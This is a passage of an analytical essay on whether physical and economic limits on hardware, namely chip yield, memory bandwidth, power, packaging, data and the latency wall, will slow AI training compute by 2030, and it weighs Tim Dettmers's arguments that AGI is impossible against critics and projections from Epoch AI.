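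Cores don't cover the whole die, though. Cerebras estimates that memory, controllers and connections may take up as much as half of it. If a defect anywhere in that half ruined the die, the yield would be about 67%. But designers can also build spares into some of these parts, so the true yield is probably between 67% and the earlier figure.

Another solution is to build a processor from several small dies, or chiplets. Suppose a manufacturer replaces one 8 cm² die with eight chiplets of 1 cm². Each chiplet has a 90.5% chance of working, so the chance that eight untested ones all work is 0.905<sup>8</sup>, which is 45% again. Chiplets help because the manufacturer can test them first and use only the good ones, throwing away about 10% of the silicon instead of 55%.

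Chiplets have drawbacks, since data has to travel between them and joining them can introduce new defects. *YAP+* (2025), a study of one bonding method, uses a density of about 0.1 particle defects per square centimetre for the joining step alone. Even so, Nvidia's Rubin combines two dies of the maximum printable size.

Cerebras does the opposite by making one processor, the WSE-3, out of most of a wafer. According to the formula, a processor that large would almost never work without spares. But the WSE-3 has 970,000 tiny cores of about 0.05 square millimetres each, and its connections can route data around broken ones. According to the company, about 46 defects would disable only 2.2 square millimetres of silicon, compared with 361 square millimetres for the 59 defects expected on a wafer of H100-sized chips.

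The comparison comes from Cerebras itself and assumes that each defect hits a separate core. Cerebras also switches off 70,000 cores, far more than 46 scattered defects would require, presumably to allow for clusters of defects and other problems. Still, it sells these processors, which would be impossible if yield followed the simple formula.

Yield is an engineering limit, and poor yield also reduces supply because each factory produces fewer usable chips. At today's defect rates, yield affects the cost of computing more than the amount that is possible. Raising the yield of an 8 cm² die from 45% to 100% would give 2.2 times as many working chips from the same wafers, just over one doubling. Yield would matter much more if smaller transistors brought many more defects, as Dettmers expects. At ten times the defect density, only about one in 3,000 8 cm² dies without spare circuits would work,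 compared with 37% of 1 cm² chiplets.

### What do the limits imply about intelligence?

These limits support a conclusion about AGI only when combined with an assumption about how much computing AGI requires. Yield mostly affects how much the hardware costs.

Memory bandwidth affects how quickly an AI system works. At 80 tokens a second, a model writes about 60 words a second, more than 20 times as fast as people speak. But many recent models reason by writing long texts to themselves before they answer, and at that speed a million tokens of reasoning takes about three and a half hours. A slower model isn't necessarily less intelligent, but bandwidth limits how much it can think before a deadline.

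The human brain runs on about 20 watts and fits inside a skull, so physics permits general intelligence within that power and space. But brains aren't made of silicon, and to compare the two we need to know how many FLOP/s a computer would need to match a brain, which nobody has measured. Cotra's report used 10<sup>15</sup>, and other estimates range from about 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup>. The table shows how much power Blackwell chips running at full speed would need for each estimate, with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

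| Estimate for the brain | Efficiency of a 20-watt brain | Blackwell chips needed | Power they would use | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s | 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per joule | 0.002 | 2.4 watts | 0.02 cents |
| 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s | 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per joule | 0.2 | 240 watts | 2.4 cents |
| 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s | 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per joule | 200 | 240,000 watts | $24 |

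On the lowest estimate of the brain's efficiency, today's chips are already more efficient than the brain. On Cotra's estimate, the brain is 12 times as efficient as today's chips, but ordinary CMOS chips could still overtake it because their limit is almost 100 times the brain's efficiency. On the highest estimate, the brain is about ten times as efficient as CMOS chips are ever likely to be.

In the same comment, Dettmers used the brain to argue for the opposite conclusion, that AGI was physically impossible on classical computers. He said that the brain packs computing power far more densely than any classical computer ever will, because a silicon copy would overheat and nobody could manufacture it. AGI doesn't have to be as small or efficient as a brain, though he may be right that engineers will never build a silicon brain that runs on 20 watts. Even on the highest estimate in the table,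 the electricity costs about as much per hour as many people earn. The chips would cost more, perhaps $240 an hour if electricity is still about a tenth of the hardware's price.

Dettmers anticipated this reply and argued that adding more chips eventually stops helping because communication between them takes too long. His conclusion therefore depends less on the brain's efficiency than on how many chips can work together and how much computing AGI needs.

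People who expect AGI soon can also read too much into the brain's 20 watts. That figure is the power a brain uses to run, and doesn't account for the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced its design. The table also assumes software that uses each operation as effectively as the brain does. Nobody knows how to write such software, and more efficient chips wouldn't solve that problem.

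## How much more computing do these limits allow by 2030?

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated how large a training run a company could carry out by 2030. The largest runs had reached about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and were growing about fourfold a year. Six more years at that rate would bring them to 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI concluded that a run of that size would probably be feasible. It did not predict whether anyone would pay for the computers, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

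The study looked at four constraints separately. Each range in the table is an 80% interval.

| Constraint | Largest feasible run by 2030 (FLOP) | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10<sup>28</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> | A campus can get 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) |
| Power across many US sites | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> | Data-centre power grows 10% to 30% a year |
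| Chip manufacturing | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> | Chip output grows 30% to 100% a year |
| Training data | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> | Images and video can stand in for text |
| Latency | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> | How much text a model can usefully process at once |

### Power, chips and data

Epoch AI estimated the power a run would need by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100 chips drawing a total of 27 megawatts (MW). A run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP is about 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, calculating with shorter numbers to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 GW.

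Epoch AI projected that American data centres would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030 and that uses other than AI would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If one company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for a single run, it would have about 8 GW, slightly more than the run would need. The 30 GW is a small difference between two large numbers, so it depends heavily on the growth rate. The central projection assumes growth of 15% a year. At 10%, only about 12 GW would be left for AI, and at 20%, about 60 GW.

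A six-month training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would take about 16 million chips as fast as the H100, if they averaged 40% of their top speed on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI assumed that one company could get about a fifth of the world's supply, so the total supply would have to be nearly 100 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same total speed). Epoch AI expected production to be limited mainly by high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, the process that joins the memory to the processor. Silicon wafers were less of an obstacle, since the H100s expected in 2024 needed only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that type of chip.

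The limit set by data has the widest range of estimates. The largest known training sets held about 15 trillion tokens, and the indexed web held about 500 trillion, over 30 times as many. Developers usually enlarge a model in proportion to its data, so 30 times the data means 900 times the compute, or about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. Images and video could add roughly 400 trillion tokens if each image or second of video is worth 22 tokens, but published methods imply anything from 2 to 290. Because compute grows with the square of the data, an estimate of the data that is twice too high makes the compute limit four times too high. Epoch AI left out text written by AI models, which might remove the data limit but require about twice the compute.

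### The latency wall

Some steps in training have to happen one after another. A developer feeds the model a batch of text, works out how to adjust every parameter, and makes the adjustments before starting the next batch. Within each batch, the calculation goes through the model's layers in order and then back again. Chips need a few microseconds to start each calculation and a few more to exchange results. Adding chips doesn't shorten these delays, so a training run of fixed length has a maximum size, a limit Epoch AI calls the latency wall.

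In one of its examples, each layer takes at least 120 microseconds per batch and training lasts nine months. The published figures imply a model with about 850 layers, so each batch takes at least a tenth of a second and training can process about 230 million batches. If each batch has 60 million tokens, as GPT-4's is rumoured to, the model sees 1.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> tokens. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, it can have 700 trillion parameters. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so the limit is 6 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP. In another example, slower communication between servers raises the minimum time per layer to 400 microseconds and lowers the limit to 7 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP.

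Larger batches would raise this limit, because the model would need fewer of them. But beyond a "critical batch size", adding more text to a batch barely improves each adjustment to the model. Nobody knows how quickly this critical size grows as models improve.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, derived a formula for the wall. The largest possible run is proportional to

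(*bT*/*Lt*)<sup>2</sup>

where *b* is the number of tokens in a batch, *T* is the length of the run, *L* is the number of layers and *t* is the delay per layer. Doubling the batch size therefore allows a run four times as large. With batches of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and three months of training, they put the limit at about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP.

This is close to the 6 × 10<sup>31</sup> in Epoch AI's example, but the agreement is weak confirmation, because Epoch AI took its figure for the delay within a chip from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's measurements and the differences between the two estimates nearly cancel. Epoch AI assumed batches 15 times as large and training three times as long, which raises the limit about 2,000-fold, but also more layers and longer delays, which lower it about 800-fold.

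Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also found a softer limit at a much smaller scale. Above about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in three months, H100s connected in the usual way would spend more and more of their time waiting for data. Doubling the number of chips would still speed up training, but by only about 60% to 70%, and at the latency wall it would bring no gain. A run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP is well past the 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> threshold. That threshold would rise to about 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP if all the chips could exchange data as fast as the eight in one server do.

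Both are engineering limits, and better training methods could raise them substantially. If batches can grow as fast as researchers at DeepSeek have reported, the latency wall could be as high as 3 × 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP. A run of that size would use more energy than the world uses in a year, so power would limit training runs long before latency did.

### How the projections compare with 2025 and 2026

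The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to outside estimates. Fourfold growth from the study's starting point would have reached about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> by the middle of that year, so these runs were ahead of the trend. Developers rarely publish these figures, and a larger run may have taken place since.

Data centres are easier to track because satellites can photograph them. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest in November was Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, with about 1,037 MW for computing equipment. Colossus 2 in Tennessee was second with 946 MW, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was third with 824 MW. About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A single campus has therefore probably reached 1 GW, the low end of the 2024 projection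 for 2030, about four years early.

The high end is less certain. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate it would reach 5 GW in the autumn of 2028. But the largest site on Epoch AI's list of planned data centres, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should have only about 2.3 GW when it is complete in 2028. Unless companies soon start much larger sites, the trend will slow.

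Computing speed has grown faster than power use because newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI finds that the record computing speed at a single site has doubled every seven months (about 3.3-fold a year). It expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. On the 2024 study's assumptions, a site of that size could perform about 1.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in a six-month training run, 28 times the largest estimate for a 2025 run. Companies could therefore use equipment they already have to train models much larger than the largest known ones, if they stopped using it for experiments and for serving customers.

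A run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would still need about 15 times as many H100-equivalents as Colossus 2. The largest site planned for the start of 2028 would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents. A developer could combine several sites, and Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind has already trained models across more than one campus.

The world's supply of chips also looks sufficient so far. *Largest AI Data Center*, a copy of Epoch AI's notes on these figures, puts total sales through 2025 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The total would have to grow by 38% a year to reach 100 million by the end of 2030. That is well within the growth rates Epoch AI projected in 2024, provided that suppliers can keep expanding.

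### Which constraint binds now?

According to the 2024 study, power would run short first, followed by chips. Later work at Epoch AI similarly suggested that companies could probably get enough chips and capital but might lack power, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. At the end of 2026, however, memory appears to be the tightest constraint on the industry as a whole.

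Samsung has already allocated all of its 2027 production of HBM4, the current generation. It expects the shortage to worsen that year and continue into 2028. Its competitor SK Hynix estimates that demand for HBM is about twice the supply and says the shortage could last until 2030. CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026), a Russian trade report, relays both forecasts. Samsung says spending more won't quickly solve the problem because the next generations of HBM need larger chips with more layers of wiring, so each chip takes up more of a factory's capacity.

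Other executives expect much the same. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027 and sees little chance of supply matching demand before late 2028. *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply* (Fan, 2026) reports that Intel's chief executive thinks the shortage could be worse in 2027 than in 2026. Memory companies benefit from such warnings, because customers who fear a shortage sign long contracts. But Samsung's operating profit rose almost ninefold in a year, which is hard to explain unless memory is scarce.

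Some people doubt that the shortage will last. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes investors who worry that record spending on data centres will end in oversupply. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raises the risk of overcapacity. These doubters accept that memory is scarce now, but disagree with the manufacturers about 2028 and later.

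Packaging capacity is also scarce, but it has expanded quickly. TSMC's main process for joining processors to memory handled about 14,000 to 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates of over 106,000 a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. Capacity has therefore nearly doubled each year, close to the top of the range Epoch AI projected. The number of finished chips has grown more slowly than the number of wafers because newer AI chips are larger, so fewer fit on each wafer.

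The 2027 target may be hard to meet. Chipmaking tools now take up to eight months to arrive, and Nvidia's Rubin chips may take up to seven times as long to test as its chips from two generations earlier. In NDTV's *As AI Pushes Growth Of Semiconductors, Chip Packaging Gets Competitive*, an industry executive says Nvidia is paying billions of dollars to expand another company's packaging plants.

Power differs from the other limits because it depends so much on location. The 2024 study found that developers could build gas and solar plants in under two years, but that transmission lines took about ten and new power plants waited an average of five years to connect to the grid. Osmonbekov's *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (2026) describes the same mismatch. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026) disputes the claim of a national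 electricity shortage and argues that the difficulties are local. A company with a good site can therefore keep growing while another waits years for a connection.

Latitude Media reports an estimate that AI's power capacity in the United States could rise from 5 GW to 50 GW by 2030, well above the 30 GW in Epoch AI's central projection. But Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook* reports that grid constraints and high costs have since lowered projections for data centres. The US-based Electric Power Research Institute expects gigawatt training runs by 2028 but is less sure about larger ones, according to S&P Global.

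Power does not yet appear to be the main constraint on the whole industry. The record for power at a single site has kept rising, and memory makers have sold their output a year or more ahead. If power were the main constraint, we would expect construction of large sites to slow and chips to pile up unused. Power could still become the tighter constraint later in the decade, because chip factories can expand faster than transmission networks.

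### Can companies keep paying?

Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose from $224 billion in 2024 to $413 billion in 2025 (Quartz, 2026). After their first-quarter results, the four companies planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The 2024 study put the cost of a record training run at hundreds of billions of dollars. A few companies' combined budget for one year now covers that amount, although most of the money goes to other uses.

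In August 2026, Epoch AI's researchers concluded from a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Two months earlier, though, Epoch AI had projected that capital spending at those four companies and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors, who could refuse.

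Spending also grows more slowly than training runs have. It is rising by about 75% a year, and the study assumed that the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years, so the compute companies can buy grows about 2.5-fold a year. Training runs can grow four- or fivefold a year for a while if developers use a larger share of their chips for one run or train for longer, but the share can't exceed 100%, and a run that takes years will use outdated methods by the time it ends.

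### How long does the headroom last?

Suppose the largest training run uses *C* FLOP and grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years it uses *Cg*<sup>*t*</sup>. Setting this equal to the limit and solving for *t* gives

years left = ln(headroom) / ln(*g*)

where the headroom is the limit divided by *C*. From 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP is a factor of 400. At fivefold growth, that lasts ln(400)/ln(5), or 3.7 years. Starting from the middle of 2025, runs would reach the limit in early 2029.

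The table repeats the calculation for other limits and growth rates. Growth of 3.3-fold a year matches the record for computing speed at one site, and 2.5-fold matches the estimate from spending.

| Limit (FLOP) | Headroom | Years at 5-fold growth | Years at 3.3-fold growth | Years at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 40 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 400 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
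| 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 4,000 | 5.2 | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 40,000 | 6.6 | 8.9 | 11.6 |

If computing grows fivefold a year, it reaches a limit ten times higher only 1.4 years later. The study's range for power across many sites runs from 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, and growth at that rate would cross it in less than three years. Even a poorly known limit can therefore be quite informative about when rapid growth must slow. The growth rate matters more, because with a limit of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, halving growth from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year delays reaching the limit by 2.8 years, about as much as raising it a hundredfold.

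The formula assumes a fixed limit, but supply limits rise. If the limit grows by a factor *r* each year, the headroom lasts ln(headroom) / (ln(*g*) − ln(*r*)) years. If demand doubles every year and suppliers raise the limit by half each year, a headroom of eight lasts a little over seven years instead of three. Once the headroom runs out, growth can continue, but no faster than supply grows.

None of this shows whether AGI needs 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. Cotra's estimates of the training requirement range from a level developers passed years ago to 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, a billion times the top of Epoch AI's range for the latency wall. If the true requirement is 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, a limit of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> won't delay AGI. If it is 10<sup>31</sup> with the methods of 2025, the limit rules out AGI by 2030 only if those methods become less than 50 times as efficient by then. If algorithms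 keep tripling in efficiency each year, five years of progress would reduce that requirement to about 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, which is below the limit.

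## How have predictions that hardware limits would stop AI fared?

Engineers predicted the end of progress in computing long before anyone applied the idea to AGI. Most of those predictions were wrong or too early, but one correctly identified a limit that forced companies to change how they build processors.

### The end of rising clock speeds

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why shrinking transistors made chips better in almost every way. A switching circuit uses power in proportion to

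*CV*<sup>2</sup>*f*

where *C* is its capacitance, *V* the voltage and *f* the number of switches per second, which depends on the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by 30% and lower the voltage by 30% too. The capacitance also falls by 30%, and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then uses half as much power (0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43), and twice as many fit into the same area, so the chip gets no hotter.

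This stopped working in the early 2000s. A transistor never switches off completely, and the current that leaks through it depends on its threshold voltage, the voltage at which it turns on. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts raises the leakage at least tenfold, because of the random thermal motion of electrons. Designers therefore had to stop lowering the threshold, and the supply voltage with it. At a fixed supply voltage, the same 30% shrink leaves the power per transistor unchanged and doubles the heat per square millimetre.

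Patrick Gelsinger of Intel warned in 2001 that if the trend continued, processors would give off heat as intensely as a nuclear reactor by about 2005 and a rocket nozzle by 2010. In 2004 Intel cancelled its planned 4 GHz processor and turned to putting several cores on each chip. The clock speed of its desktop processors had risen from 66 MHz in 1993 to 3 GHz in 2002. At that pace, they would now run at tens of thousands of GHz, but the fastest run at about 6 GHz.

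Anyone who extended the clock-speed trend in 2002 or expected computing to stagnate was badly wrong. Computing kept advancing through GPUs, which do thousands of calculations in parallel at modest clock speeds. In 2012 AlexNet, an image-recognition program, showed how well neural networks could run on GPUs, and nearly all the growth in AI compute has come since then.

### Forecasts of the end of Moore's law

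Moore's law concerns the number of transistors on a chip, which kept growing after clock speeds levelled off. In 1999 the Intel researcher Paul Packan warned that chipmakers had no known solutions to several problems they would face as transistors shrank below about 100 nanometres. By 2011 Intel had found several solutions. It stretched the silicon so current flowed more easily, replaced an insulating layer that had become only a few atoms thick, and reshaped the transistor so its gate surrounded the current on three sides.

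Later forecasts included specific dates. In 2013 Robert Colwell, formerly Intel's chief processor architect, expected Moore's law to end in 2020 or 2022, with the 7- or 5-nanometre generation. The industry's 2015 roadmap projected that transistors would stop shrinking after 2021. But the manufacturer TSMC began mass production of 5-nanometre chips in 2020, 3-nanometre chips in 2022 and 2-nanometre chips at the end of 2025.

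These generation names exaggerate the progress. They no longer correspond to the size of any part of a transistor, and the most closely packed wires on a 3-nanometre chip are still more than 20 nanometres apart. New generations also cost more to develop, and the fast memory cells on a chip barely shrank between the 5- and 3-nanometre generations. Colwell and the roadmap were wrong that progress would stop, but largely right that it would slow.

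These false alarms do not show that chip features can keep shrinking indefinitely. Neighbouring atoms in a silicon crystal are about a quarter of a nanometre apart, so engineers could halve a 20-nanometre spacing only about six times before reaching the distance between atoms. As chips approach that limit, each new forecast that shrinking will end is more likely to be right than the one before.

Epoch AI's 2022 forecast that GPU performance would level off between 2027 and 2035 combines a trend with the atomic limit on transistor size. In its model, transistors stop shrinking in about 2030, but designers can keep adding cores until about 2033 by using fewer transistors for each. The model takes its minimum number of transistors per core from past designs, not from physics. The lowest in the data was 600,000, and the lowest for GPUs used in machine learning was about 2.4 million. Designers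 might go lower once they have no other way to improve performance. The predicted plateau has not begun, so the forecast remains untested.

### Dettmers's estimate for the brain

In *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, Dettmers (2015) argued from physical limits that a technological singularity, in which AI progress runs away from human control, was unlikely this century. He compared the steps a neuron takes to process electrical and chemical signals with those of an image-recognition network, and estimated the brain's computing power at about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, a million times the estimate Cotra later used. He based his conclusion on this estimate and his knowledge of high-performance computing.

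Nobody can fully check that conclusion before 2100, but hardware has already reached his figure for the brain. In 2015 the fastest supercomputer managed about 3.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s on 64-bit numbers, around 30,000 times below that figure. If the Colossus 2 data centre reached the size expected for July 2026, its chips have a combined top speed of about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. Their usable speed is lower because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Still, a shortage of raw computing speed is no longer much reason to expect the singularity to be far away.

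The 10<sup>21</sup> figure may also be far too high. *Comments on the Singularity Is Nowhere Near*, a post on the Alignment Forum, disputes that running the brain's algorithms takes that much computing. In December 2025 its author withdrew many details of the opening section but said of its criticism of the figure that they were "more confident in it than ever".

In the discussion of *Comments on the Singularity Is Nowhere Near*, a reader suggested that Dettmers's analysis would be much more reasonable if it concerned whole-brain emulation, which means copying a brain in software. The reader identified the argument's main weakness. An emulation has to reproduce what neurons do, whereas an AGI only has to achieve similar results, perhaps with far less work. For example, directly combining two signals of a million values each takes a trillion multiplications, but the fast Fourier transform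 gets the same answer with thousands of times fewer. Dettmers estimated how much computing one particular method uses, but to show that AGI is out of reach, he needed the minimum that any method would require.

### Two more orders of magnitude

Dettmers's next prediction was the comment in which he called AGI physically impossible on classical computers. He posted it as tim_dettmers in about late August 2020, in a discussion on the website LessWrong called *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines*. He allowed that quantum computers might overtake classical ones in 2035 and make AGI possible by 2037. If they didn't, he expected AGI never to arrive.

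He listed physical limits, including the size of atoms, heat removal and the speed of light, and wrote that computing would hit all of them "within a couple of years". He thought two more orders of magnitude of "capability" were realistic and that mixtures of experts might add one or two more. He didn't say how to measure capability, so whether his prediction came true depends on the measure used.

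| Measure | Around 2020 | Latest figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth of one leading chip | 1.6 terabytes a second | 22 terabytes a second | 14-fold |
| Arithmetic speed of one leading chip | 3.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s (16-bit) | 1.75 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s (8-bit) | 56-fold |
| Compute for a leading training run | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP (GPT-3) | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (2025) | 1,600-fold |
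| Time horizon at 50% reliability | 30 seconds (GPT-3.5, 2022) | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | 1,440-fold |

Individual chips have stayed within two orders of magnitude, but training runs have exceeded that limit, mainly because companies connected far more chips. Dettmers had expected adding chips to stop helping, and reported that doubling the number of GPUs sometimes doubled the training time. His allowance for mixtures of experts raises the ceiling to between 1,000 and 10,000 times GPT-3's compute, which the largest runs of 2025 had not clearly passed. But the top of that range is about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and a data centre the size of Colossus 2 could perform several times that in six months.

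He also wrote that "our models will not improve much further" once computing hit these limits. This was clearly wrong, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about when he expected progress to fade, and models have improved greatly since then.

Dettmers's claim about AGI still stands, because he required a system that makes no "silly" mistakes, and today's systems make plenty. He added that if AGI only had to solve problems better than people on average, he would largely agree with Ethan Perez, another participant. Perez gave a 25% chance that developers would reach AGI by scaling and combining existing techniques, with a median date of 2029 if they did. This concession considerably weakens the physical argument. If the available computing might be enough to outperform people on average, the remaining problem is reliability, and Dettmers's list of physical boundaries doesn't show that reliability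 needs vastly more computing.

Another participant in the thread thought people were "hugely underestimating" the room to scale. They agreed that bandwidth and communication were the main difficulties, but attributed them to particular technologies that engineers could replace. Their suggestions included chiplets, stacked memory, optical connections and new types of memory chip.

The same participant answered the speed-of-light argument by comparing light with neurons. A neuron takes about five milliseconds to pass on a signal. Light travels 1,500 kilometres in that time, nearly the radius of the moon, so a computer the size of the moon could send signals between its parts about as quickly as neurons do. The speed of light therefore doesn't stop a computer from matching a brain, but the latency wall still limits training runs.

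The participant's own predictions had mixed results. Chiplets and stacked memory are now standard in leading AI chips, but in 2022 Intel abandoned 3D XPoint, one of the new memory technologies on the list. The participant also thought it plausible that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could build a model with ten million times as many parameters as GPT-3 within 15 years. After six years, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model, has about nine times as many as GPT-3. Developers have instead used much of their extra computing power to train models on more data and let them reason for longer.

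### *Why AGI Will Not Happen*

In a December 2025 essay, Dettmers argues that computing means moving information to where it is needed and combining it there. Smaller transistors reduce the resources needed to combine information, but the resources needed to move it grow with the square of the distance. For example, all levels of cache, the small memories on a processor, use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because signals travel further. He thinks the transformer, the design behind most language models, is already close to the best arrangement that physics allows.

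Dettmers also argues that linear progress in general needs exponentially growing resources. In particle physics, for example, experiments now cost billions and mostly rule theories out. AI developers avoided this problem for years because chips were also improving exponentially, so steady gains came at a roughly steady cost. He says that chips no longer improve meaningfully, and that scaling has one or perhaps two more years before further improvement becomes physically infeasible.

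Even if all of this is true, it doesn't follow that AGI will never arrive, because the essay doesn't estimate how much computing AGI needs.

Dettmers concludes that AGI will never happen partly because he defines it as the ability to do everything people can, including physical work. He argues that data from the physical world are too expensive for robots to learn the way language models did, and that many of the remaining tasks, such as stitching sleeves onto T-shirts, aren't worth automating. These are claims about cost, which can change even if physical limits don't. Because his definition includes physical work, no score on a written benchmark can refute him. A general-purpose robot that did building work and cared for patients at a competitive price would be strong evidence against his claim.

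The deadline for Dettmers's prediction about scaling is one to two years after the essay, between December 2026 and December 2027, so the period is only now beginning. Dettmers will have been wrong if the largest training runs are still growing in 2028 and producing much better models.

Early evidence is against Dettmers's prediction. Models improved a great deal during 2026, although he had suggested shortly before the essay that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau. SemiAnalysis expects companies to add 50 gigawatts of data centres in 2027. It is less sure about 2028, and considers a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas the biggest risk to construction in the United States. If a freeze did end the expansion, Dettmers's date might turn out right even though his explanation was wrong.

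His argument about diminishing returns has better support. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, says that Microsoft and OpenAI built an enormous supercomputer to train a successor to GPT-4. The resulting model "wasn't very good", and OpenAI withdrew it in July 2025. Lockwood concludes that training at that size wasn't worth the money. But physics didn't prevent the training run, and companies have kept building larger computers since.

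### Have GPUs stopped improving?

Dettmers argues in his essay that GPU performance per cost "maxed out" around 2018. He attributes later gains to features that designers can add only once, including tensor cores (circuits for matrix arithmetic), high-bandwidth memory and numbers stored in fewer bits. The table provides a test of this claim, based on Nvidia's published speeds and rough early prices of $10,000 for the V100, $30,000 for the H100 and $35,000 for the Blackwell chip.

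| Billions of FLOP/s per dollar | V100 (2017) | H100 (2022) | Blackwell (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 16-bit matrix arithmetic | 12.5 | 33 | 71 |
| Matrix arithmetic in the shortest format | 12.5 (16-bit) | 66 (8-bit) | 290 (4-bit) |

Ordinary arithmetic has barely become cheaper, as Dettmers says. But AI relies mostly on matrix arithmetic, and a dollar bought nearly six times as much 16-bit matrix arithmetic in 2024 as in 2017. New number formats can't explain that gain, and neither can the introduction of tensor cores and high-bandwidth memory, because the V100 already had both in 2017. Using shorter numbers increased the amount per dollar another fourfold. These prices include Nvidia's profit, so even if they had stopped falling, that wouldn't prove that chips had reached a physical limit.

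Dettmers has a stronger case that shorter numbers will soon stop helping. Halving the length of a number halves the data that a chip has to move and makes the arithmetic circuits smaller. But a 16-bit format can represent up to 65,536 values, an 8-bit format 256 and a 4-bit format only 16. Developers keep 4-bit numbers useful by giving each small block of them a shared scale factor, so the 16 values can cover a narrow range in one block and a wide range in another. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible, since they would leave a single bit. Dettmers thinks 4 bits is already about the best compromise and that any further change would save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse.

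Companies have begun to use this last large gain. DeepSeek V4 Pro's published weights already mix 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 16T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance*. But chips can still improve without a shorter number format. SemiAnalysis' *Jensen Math Changes Every Year* reports that Nvidia's B300 has over 50% more 4-bit computing density than the B200.

Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, does 3.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as the Blackwell chip and has 2.75 times its memory bandwidth. Dettmers had allowed for better memory but not for such a large increase in arithmetic speed. If a Rubin chip costs less than 3.5 times as much as a Blackwell chip, performance per dollar has risen again.

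### Dan Fu's reply

A week after Dettmers's essay, Dan Fu published a reply, "Yes, AGI Can Happen". Fu leads the team at Together AI that works on kernels, the low-level programs that control a GPU's calculations. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that AI is far from any hardware limit.

Fu argues that developers waste most of the computing power they already have. Engineers measure how much they use with model FLOPs utilisation, which is the arithmetic a model needs divided by the arithmetic the chips could do in the same time at top speed. Fu puts it at about 20% for recent training runs, such as DeepSeek-V3's, and often below 10% for inference.

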